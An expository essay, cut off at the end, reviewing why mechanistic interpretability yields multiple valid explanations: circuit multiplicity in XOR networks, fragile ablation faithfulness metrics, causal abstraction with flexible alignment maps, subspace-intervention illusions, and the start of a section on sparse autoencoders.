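The main test case was XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute it. They then ran every subnetwork that connected the inputs to the output, with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to divide every neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron acted as a logic gate. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit. They also tried starting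 from the algorithm. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each.

They repeated the searches on many networks, each trained on a single logic gate. The averages were:

| Starting point | Found first | Found for each | Total per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 52.3 perfect circuits | 2,270 interpretations | 107,000 |
| Algorithm | 2.70 perfectly aligned algorithms | 2.84 mappings | 9.86 |

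As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

It is hard to say what this implies for language models. They are vastly larger, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also perform many more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, presumably because the networks had less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

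There is also less to disagree about than the totals suggest. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the four algorithms, out of 56 candidates, that fit perfectly. One is "A or B, and not both". Another is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. A third works out XOR and then needlessly checks again that A or B is true.

Other differences are more serious. In the same network, one neuron computes NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) if activations above −0.003 count as 1, and NOR (true only if both inputs are 0) if the threshold is 0.321. Its activation is evidently high when neither input is 1, low when both are, and somewhere between when one is. The interpreter has to decide whether the middle value counts as 1 or 0. Shagrir described the same ambiguity in a device with three voltages.

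### Counting or OR

A network simple enough to work out by hand shows what it would take to settle such a case. Let *a* and *b* be inputs of 0 or 1, and let relu replace negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = relu(a + b)

h₂ = relu(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The network computes XOR. If neither input is 1, then h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 and the output is 0. If one input is 1, then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and the output is 1. If both are 1, then h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and the output is 0.

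The second neuron computes AND, but the first has two plausible readings. It might count how many inputs are 1, so that the output is the count minus twice the AND. Or it might compute OR, with activations of 1 and 2 both meaning "true", so that the output is 1 when OR is true and AND is false. Both readings give the right answer for all four input pairs.

An interchange intervention can separate them. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but replaces h₁ with its value from (1, 1), which is 2. The output is then 2 − 0 = 2. The counting reading predicts 2. The OR reading predicts 1, because OR is true for both inputs and the replacement should change nothing. These are all the combinations that such swaps can produce:

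| h₁ | h₂ | Output | Prediction of the OR reading | Output above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The counting reading predicts the output exactly in every row. The OR reading gives the wrong number for six of the 16 ways to choose one input to run and another to take h₁ from. Changing the OR reading's last step would not fix this, because any rule that uses only OR and AND has to give the same answer in the second and third rows, where the network gives 1 and 2.

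But suppose we treat the output only as a bit, which is 1 if the output is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Then the OR reading and the counting reading are both right in every row, and no further swap could separate them. So whether the two readings can be separated depends on what we take the network's behaviour to be. The difference between 1 and 2 matters if a later system does arithmetic with the output, in which case h₁ is a counter, but not if a user only checks whether the output is above 0.5.

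The OR reading arguably doesn't have to cover the case where h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, because those values never occur together on a real input. This is a reasonable objection, but it also applies to many other interventions, including most of those that researchers use to find circuits in language models.

### Backup components and ablation scores

The best-studied circuit in a language model concerns sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a set of attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. They also found backup heads, which contribute more when a researcher ablates the main ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues found the same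 kind of compensation and named it the Hydra effect. Backup heads are a real case of the redundancy that Cummins illustrated with kidneys.

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and seeing how much of the behaviour remains. For the sentence above, they measure how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" and report the percentage of this preference that the circuit preserves. Wang and colleagues reported 87%.

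In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes to the method. The score rose substantially when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. It fell when they replaced activations with values from another prompt rather than with averages over many prompts. Some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well over 100%, so the circuit usually gave "Mary" a larger advantage than the whole model did.

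Even the order of the arithmetic affects what percentage of the model's preference a circuit appears to reproduce. Suppose the model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's preference is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

Some of this is just a problem of measurement, which the field could fix by agreeing on a convention. But Miller and colleagues also show that the method of ablation can change which circuit is correct. They studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries information about each character's position. Ablating this connection by setting it to zero makes the program fail, which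 implies that the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so by that test the connection is not part of the circuit.

An earlier team had treated the circuit found by setting components to zero as the correct one, and concluded that three automated search methods failed to recover it fully. The search methods used replacement values from other inputs, or approximated this. When Miller and colleagues compared their results with the circuit for this kind of ablation, all three methods could recover it perfectly. Both circuits were correct, but for different tasks, one of which included working out positions. The same applies to "John and Mary", where setting components to zero tests the whole process, including how the model predicts that a name should come next. Using averages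 over similar sentences leaves that prediction intact and tests only the choice of name.

The problem persists in newer work. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeroing and replacement give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. It also finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

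### Different circuits, same computation?

If two searches return different circuits, the model might use different computations, or the searches might have picked different parts of the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence like A B C D … A B C with D. They filled the sequences with words ranging from rare to very common and extracted 75 circuits from five models in the Pythia family. Their search method removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold.

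A circuit extracted with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits for rare words were larger and each range of word frequency had connections of its own. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the circuit search within one range also gave different circuits. This is probably because, when either of two connections can do a job, the search removes one, and small differences in the data determine which.

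A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also tested their method on small transformers trained to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised pairs. They checked that the two rules relied on different components, and the method detected the difference. They add that it could have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or specialisation at particular positions in the text.

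*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* thus suggests that many apparent disagreements between circuits come from the search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two results may well be compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their method fixed and changed the words, whereas changing the method can change the task, as it did in the compiled transformer.

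The circuit found also depends on what counts as one behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a model may process examples with the same task label in different ways. Its method first groups examples by how the model seems to process them, then finds a circuit for each group. The behaviour is then partly discovered from the model, although someone still has to choose the initial dataset and decide how similar two computations must be to share a group.

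Whether a model appears to use a stable mechanism for a task can also depend on the size of the components studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The large components recurred across examples of a task, but much the same components also appeared in circuits for other tasks. The neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

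Circuits for the same behaviour can differ in substance. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks trained to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even, all of which were 100% accurate. The study measured the size of the smallest group of units that carried the answer, meaning that replacing their activations changed the output accordingly more than 90% of the time. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Knowing exactly how a network's outputs depend on its inputs was therefore not enough to predict its structure.

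### Usefulness and simplicity

One reply is to accept several explanations of the same behaviour. Like Sharkey and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations could be judged by whether they help people predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

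The comparison works well for differences in labelling, and for the XOR network if its output is a bit. It works badly for backup components, because someone who disables a circuit to stop a model from doing something needs to know whether a second circuit will take over. Whether a set of explanations is good enough depends on what they are for, so this reply requires deciding which of the network's abilities matter and what one wants to do with them.

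Another option is to add criteria, most obviously simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation still remained, and they doubt that having one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favour of a completely different one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which choosing the simplest circuit fails. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is A OR B. If a researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero, A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. A researcher who prefers simple circuits would reject the pair, which is the only accurate description of the whole network, and would then be unable to choose between A and B, because they play identical roles.

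Further interventions solve the problem. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but someone who thought that only B mattered would predict 0. The equivalent test on B rules out the account on which only A matters. This leaves the account on which both matter, without requiring a theory of what the network is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that this is much harder in a large network, where some paths may be active only in certain contexts and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them. Still, this kind of ambiguity seems temporary, unlike the choice between counting and OR, where there are no more swaps to try once the output is treated only as a bit.

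### Treating equivalent readings as one

Perhaps some of the rival interpretations are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. It then proposes a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is.

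The test first makes variants of each network by changing only components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether the first network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. Similarity means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is near 1 if the two networks work in the same way, since either the variant or the second network could then be closer, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

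Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They designed six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them to find duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms. On the "John and Mary" task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

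This is an advance because it could let researchers study a small model and apply the result to a large one. But to make the variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva needed to know which components were outside the circuit, so the test depends on earlier circuit searches, and mistakes in those searches could affect its results. The test also requires choosing how much detail an interpretation includes, and Sun and Toneva argue that equivalence makes no sense without that choice. The score of 0.43 shows why, because the four sorting algorithms count as one interpretation if "it sorts" is detailed enough, and as several if the order of the steps matters.

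The definition also does not make the two readings of the XOR network equivalent, even though that network fits both when its output is a bit. A different network, whose first neuron gives 1 whether one or both inputs are 1, fits the OR reading but not the counting reading, which requires that neuron to give different values for one and two.

### Stating the quantity being estimated

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run a great many comparisons without correcting for the number of them, and some had come out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has similar problems and separates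 four ways in which a finding can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed, the dataset or the settings.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers show that they can read a concept from the activations and then report that the network computes it.

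Bayat Makou and colleagues got a different circuit when they repeated a search, partly because of estimation error. The two copies of X are a case of non-identifiability. If someone tests a circuit with averages over similar sentences but claims to have found everything the model does to produce "Mary", the measurement does not match the claim.

Running the same analysis on a network with random weights can help with some of these problems. In one experiment, probes using the activations of any layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than chance. But they didn't do significantly better on any layer than on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. The probes were presumably relying on information that was already in the words. This comparison can expose a false discovery, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that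 both fit the trained network.

For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state exactly what they are estimating. They should specify which questions an explanation has to answer and how much weight each has (μ), which explanations are allowed (E), and how to measure a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation *e* is then its average over the questions *q*:

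L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

The XOR network fits this scheme. The questions are the 16 possible swaps of h₁, and the allowed explanations are counting and OR. If D is 1 whenever the predicted number is wrong, counting has an error of 0 and OR has an error of 6/16 (0.375), so the task is identifiable. If D compares only bits, both have an error of 0, and the right report is "counting or OR". Asking fewer questions would not help, because when at least one explanation is perfect, removing questions cannot reduce the number of perfect explanations.

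This reply seems the most useful, because it separates disagreements about the network from disagreements about the question. Once researchers fix the three choices, the answer is a matter of fact that more data or better interventions can help to find. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the right choices depend on the purpose. Researchers have to decide whether to treat the outputs they compare as numbers or bits, and whether the ability they want to explain includes working out positions.

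These decisions require much less than a full functional theory. A researcher can say that the output is a number, and rely on the swaps for the rest, without guessing that h₁ is a counter. A researcher who starts from an algorithm has to commit to more, because the search can only find algorithms that someone has proposed. The result also depends on how freely the researcher may match activations to the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues allowed only simple mappings from small groups of neurons to 0s and 1s, but still usually found more than one that fitted.

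## How a free mapping lets any algorithm fit any network

More algorithms will fit if researchers allow more complicated mappings than Méloux and colleagues did. With no limit on the mapping, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers will fit almost any network that also gives them, so researchers would learn very little about the network from a perfect fit.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

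The usual framework for these tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that every permitted intervention has the same effect on both.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ. For example, the answer is "yes" for two circles beside two stars, and also for a circle and a square beside a star and a cross. One obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. L is true if the first pair matches, R is true if the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" if L and R are equal.

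Geiger and his co-authors also give a small hand-built network for the task. In a simplified version, the inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each 0 or 1, and there are four hidden neurons:

h₁ = relu(a − b)

h₂ = relu(b − a)

h₃ = relu(c − d)

h₄ = relu(d − c)

h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if *a* and *b* match, and one of them is 1 if *a* and *b* differ. The other pair of neurons does the same for *c* and *d*. Later neurons output "yes" if both pairs are at zero or neither is.

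A natural alignment map says that h₁ and h₂ together stand for L, which is true when both are 0. To test it, a researcher runs the network on a base input with h₁ and h₂ taken from a source input, and the algorithm on the same base input with L taken from the source. Over *n* such swaps, the interchange accuracy is:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ [network(baseᵢ, h ← h(sourceᵢ)) = algorithm(baseᵢ, L ← L(sourceᵢ))]

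The square bracket is worth 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if they are not.

This map scores 100%. If the researcher had aligned L with h₁ alone, the score would have been 11/16, or about 69%. There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source for *a* and *b*, and *c* and *d* don't affect whether the answers agree. When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0) or (1, 1), h₂ stays at 1, so the network still answers as if the pair differed. That makes two errors. When the source is (0, 1) and the base is any of the other three pairs, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, so the network answers as if the pair matched, although the source pair differs. That makes three more errors.

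### Learning a rotation

In trained networks, groups of neurons rarely correspond so neatly to an algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier search of a network trained on the pairs task found no groups of neurons that corresponded to L and R. Rotating the activations of a hidden layer was enough to reveal L and R.

An example with two neurons shows why a rotation can help. Suppose L and R are each 1 when true and 0 when false, and the neurons' activations are u = L + R and v = L − R. Neither neuron represents L alone, because both activations also depend on R. But u + v = 2L and u − v = 2R, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that depends only on L and another that depends only on R.

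Suppose the base input has L = 1 and R = 0, so u = 1 and v = 1. The source has L = 0 and R = 1, so u = 1 and v = −1. Taking u + v from the source and keeping u − v from the base gives u = 0 and v = 0. This is the network's usual state when neither pair matches, so it answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Swapping either neuron alone would give "no".

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. For each swap, it rotates the activations of both inputs, replaces one input's coordinates for a variable with the other's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the algorithm's answer more probable by reducing the sum of −log p(the algorithm's answer) over all the swaps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that some of the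 rotated coordinates stand for no variable and hold activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Researchers originally had to choose how many coordinates to assign to each variable, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this too.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect alignments on an equality task and on lexical entailment, where the network judges whether one word's meaning implies another's, as "dog" implies "animal". The part for equality could not be broken down into representations of its two objects, but the part that seemed to represent entailment could be broken down into representations of the individual words. A perfect score for "this word entails that one" was therefore compatible with a layer that stored only the words. In this case,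 examining the structure more closely was enough to reveal the difference.

### The theorem

A rotation is a fairly restricted kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They prove that there is then a map with 100% interchange accuracy between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

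- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as sentences and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable one of its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network always gets the task right.

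The proof in effect constructs a lookup table. Suppose a network computes XOR, and one of its layers has a different activation pattern for each of the four inputs. The map translates each pattern into two coordinates and writes the identity of the *whole* input into both. Replacing the base input's first coordinate with the source input's makes the two coordinates identify different inputs, such as (1, 1) for the source and (0, 1) for the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into an unused activation pattern that makes the network give the same answer as the algorithm.

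One algorithm has the first input as its variable and answers 1 if that differs from the second. After the swap, both inputs are 1, so it answers 0. Another algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. If the swap replaces only the result of the "at least one" check, this algorithm answers 1, because the source passes that check and the base does not have two 1s. Each algorithm's map sends the same combination to a different place. The maps have only 12 mismatched combinations to assign, and both algorithms then get a perfect score. Neither map depends on how the network computed the layer, provided the layer keeps the four inputs distinct.

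The conditions seem fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different activations for different inputs. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, which no computer has, but that seems unlikely to matter much for the few variables in a typical study.

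When a layer discards information, even a free map can't recover it. The XOR network with h₁ = relu(a + b) and h₂ = relu(a + b − 1) has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0). No map from those activations could recover the first input, so an algorithm that needs that variable at that layer cannot fit. Structural evidence rules out such an algorithm without any theory of what the network is for.

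### Fitting untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn three kinds of map: groups of neurons, linear maps (rotations, with or without reflections), and reversible neural networks, which can represent much more complicated functions.

They used the pairs task and the "John and Mary" task. For the latter, the algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appeared, and used it to choose the name to predict. They tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task.

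| Network | Solves the task? | Map | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on pairs | yes | linear | falls substantially in the third layer |
| Small network trained on pairs | yes | flexible | near-perfect in every layer |
| Small untrained network | no | flexible | above 80% |
| Pythia models of every size, untrained | no | flexible | perfect |
| Two smallest Pythia models, trained | no | flexible | lower than before training |
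| Largest Pythia model tested, trained | yes | linear | close to perfect |

The results for the pairs task cover algorithms that compute L, or both L and R. From the results with linear maps, one might conclude that these variables are present in early layers and largely gone by the third, but this pattern disappears with flexible maps. This is probably because the third layer still contains faint traces of the original inputs. Among the sampled inputs, the closest two with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart in that layer, compared with about 0.09 for the closest two with different answers. A flexible map can magnify such traces, whether or not the rest of the network uses them.

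The untrained networks are harder to explain, because they don't meet the condition of solving the task. They can still score well because every swapped activation passes through the map on its way back into the network, and the map can learn to produce activations that happen to lead to the right name. In that case the map has learned the task, not the network. One warning sign is an interchange accuracy higher than the network's accuracy without interventions, which Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw even with linear maps.

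One algorithm did not fit under any of the three kinds of map. It copied the first object of the first pair into a variable and worked out the answer from there, and its score stayed around 50%. The flexible map never got above 55% even on the 1.28 million swaps used to train it, but when trained on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of them right. This suggests that the map was too small to hold the enormous lookup table that the proof requires. In practice, then, flexible maps fit many algorithms to many networks, but they do not work for every combination.

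A perfect score supports an algorithm only if a network that worked differently would probably have scored lower. The largest Pythia model began to do the "John and Mary" task around step 3,000 of its training, but the score from an eight-layer flexible map was near-perfect throughout training, even when the model's weights were random. The scores alone therefore could not show whether the model had learned the task.

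### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers had already found a similar problem with the simplest account of what it takes to run a program. On this account, a physical system runs a program if some mapping pairs the system's states with the program's states so that they follow the same sequence. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four states, and a program passes through states A, B, A and C. Anyone can label the rock's first and third states A, its second B and its fourth C, and on this account the rock has run the program.

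Chalmers replied with two further requirements, which Geiger and colleagues summarise. A program's state usually has several components, such as the values of different variables, and each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails because the labels cover only what it did that afternoon, and not what would have happened if the second state had been C.

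Causal abstraction makes this reply precise. An interchange intervention tests what would happen if one variable changed and the others were left alone, and the rock's labels don't determine the result. Chalmers's reply also shows that the triviality in neural networks is narrower than the one Putnam and Searle had in mind. The theorem applies only when the network and the algorithm solve the same task, so only what happens between the input and the output remains open.

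But Sutter's maps also meet the demand for counterfactuals, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce. They succeed because the requirement for separate parts excludes very little when a part can be any coordinate of any reversible function, as the theorem allows. If each variable had to correspond to a separate group of neurons, the lookup table would not work, and most of the neuron-by-neuron maps that Sutter and colleagues tried scored poorly. So Chalmers's reply applies here only if researchers have an independent reason to prefer certain parts.

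Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map gives an experimenter reliable control over the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

Their own example shows what accepting this involves. A circuit for the pairs task computes L and, separately, the final answer, which it copies to the output. It never computes R. But R can be recovered by checking whether L equals the answer, so a suitable map translates this circuit into the algorithm that computes L and R and then compares them. Changing L in the circuit has no effect on the output, because no later step uses it. To give L the effect it has in the algorithm, the experimenter also has to replace the rule that computes the answer with one that ignores the first pair. This gives the experimenter some control over the output, but only by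 supplying much of the mechanism. An ordinary intervention on L would have shown that the circuit doesn't use it.

### Can a swap create its own pathway?

Even a rotation can make a network look as though it uses a variable that it doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied interventions on subspaces, meaning one or more directions in the space of activations. They found that swapping the activations in a subspace can change the output as if it had changed a feature, when it has instead activated a "dormant parallel pathway" that the network was not otherwise using.

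Three neurons are enough to produce the effect. Let the input *x* be 1 or −1:

a = x (no later neuron reads it)

b = 0 on every input

c = x

The network answers "yes" if c + 3b is above 0. In ordinary runs, *c* does all the work.

Suppose someone treats the direction a + b as the place where the network stores *x*. They run the network on x = −1 and swap in the value of a + b from x = 1, leaving a − b as it was. Before the swap, *a* is −1 and *b* is 0. Afterwards, a + b is 1 and a − b is −1, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. The total c + 3b is now −1 + 3 = 2, and the answer changes to "yes", as it should if *x* had changed. The opposite swap also works, so the direction scores 100%, even though the output does not depend on *a*, and *b* is always 0 without the swap.

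Makelov and colleagues looked for further evidence that would show when a subspace is the right one, rather than concluding that researchers should stop using such swaps. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the proposed definition. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments. Sutter and colleagues add that the dispute depends partly on which definition of causation one uses.

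In the three-neuron network, swapping *a + b* controls the answer, but the network does not use *a + b* to carry *x*. Measuring *b* on ordinary inputs, or swapping *a* and *b* separately, shows the difference and leaves little to disagree about. Large networks are harder to settle because few of their components will be completely unread or exactly constant. A pathway that is inactive on a researcher's examples might also be a backup that operates on other inputs, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Whether it counts as part of the mechanism then depends on which inputs the explanation is supposed to cover.

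### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup tables. Geiger and colleagues list many studies that apparently succeeded in using linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, truthfulness, game positions and much else. They point out that all this work assumes linear maps can find the relevant structure if it is there. A search restricted to linear maps can't discover that a network stores a variable in some other way.

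The way neurons compute gives some independent reason to expect linear storage. A neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a linearly stored variable in one step. But several layers together can also read many variables that are not stored linearly, and some small networks do seem to store information this way. In recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, the direction of a vector recorded which symbol it was, while the vector's order of magnitude recorded the symbol's position.

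For large language models, the evidence is less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. These statements can be reconciled under a looser definition of "linear", which requires only that a rotation can pick out the plane containing the circle, even though it can't straighten the circle so that a single axis gives the day.

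The best evidence for linear maps in Sutter's experiments is that the linear map's score rose as the largest Pythia model got better at the "John and Mary" task during training, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this might incline one towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The rise does show that the linear score responds to something that training changed. Linearity therefore looks like an assumption with some support, but it may hold for one variable and fail for another. A linear map with a perfect score can also identify the wrong mechanism, as the three-neuron network shows.

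A more flexible approach is to allow any map but prefer simple ones. It is then hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. For example, it is unclear whether a one-layer map that scores 90% gives a better account of the network than an eight-layer map that scores 100%. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. They proposed several ways to penalise or measure complexity but, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled the matter.

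Comparing networks avoids part of this problem. Simpler maps reached high scores only as training progressed, and a researcher can measure how much better the same map does on a trained network than on an untrained copy. On the largest Pythia model, the difference was almost nothing for the eight-layer map but large for the linear map. This empirical comparison doesn't require deciding in advance exactly how simple a map should be. But it shows only that training made the algorithm easier to find. A different algorithm might have become easier to find too, and the ranking could change with another measure of simplicity.

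How demanding a test on new inputs is depends on how they differ from the training inputs. A lookup table should fail on entries it doesn't contain, and interchange accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained the map for the "John and Mary" task on one set of names and tested it on another. Their other scores also came from held-out examples, but new sentences with familiar names were not enough to expose the problem.

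Generalisation is probably the best of these restrictions, because a map can fail the test for reasons that nobody built into it. But a map might also fail because it had too few names to learn from, even though the network uses the algorithm. And a flexible map with enough varied examples might learn a general solution to the task, and could then pass even on an untrained network. A good test would therefore use inputs of a new kind and compare the result with an untrained copy of the network, a control that is also useful for learned features.

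Geiger and colleagues base their account of explanation on the same idea. Suppose a child succeeds at the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, the same steps should work when arrows pointing up and down replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, then whatever stood for "the faces match" did not represent sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues cite similar work on language models, in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task. In one such task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant gave the price in a different currency.

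On this account, linearity is a guide rather than a requirement. The right class of maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one task to another. The map should pick out parts that are "native" to how the system works, since only those are likely to keep predicting its behaviour. This seems right, but it gives researchers no direct way to recognise a native part. They have to infer it from successful predictions or from knowledge of how the system learns. They also have to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. A model that handles dollars and pounds but not lira has failed at comparing prices in general, but perhaps not at comparing them in the currencies its developers care about.

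Judging algorithms by interchange accuracy alone also makes it hard to say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network does the pairs task correctly except for one combination of shapes, which it treats as matching when they differ. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, while the ordinary algorithm, which compares the pairs properly, fits slightly less well. If we choose the more accurate algorithm, the network has made no mistake according to that algorithm. We can say that the network *misrepresents* the shapes only if we prefer the ordinary algorithm despite its lower accuracy.

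Geiger and colleagues suggest two grounds for doing so. The simpler algorithm might predict more about new cases, or the larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. Both grounds are partly empirical. For example, if further training on other shapes also removed the exception, that would be a reason to think the network had been comparing pairs all along, but imperfectly.

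## Features that depend on the tool that extracts them

A researcher has to propose an algorithm's variables before testing whether a network implements the algorithm. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require this step because it learns a dictionary of directions from a layer's activations alone. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the features the network uses.

### The objective and its choices

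A sparse autoencoder has a direction dᵢ for each dictionary entry. Given a layer's activations x, it works out a strength fᵢ for each entry, which is never negative. It then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each direction by its strength and adding everything up, plus a constant:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The term on the left is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises using many entries at once and is often the sum of the strengths. Researchers usually call the entries "latents" or "features", but "entry" is safer here because the dispute is about whether entries match the network's features.

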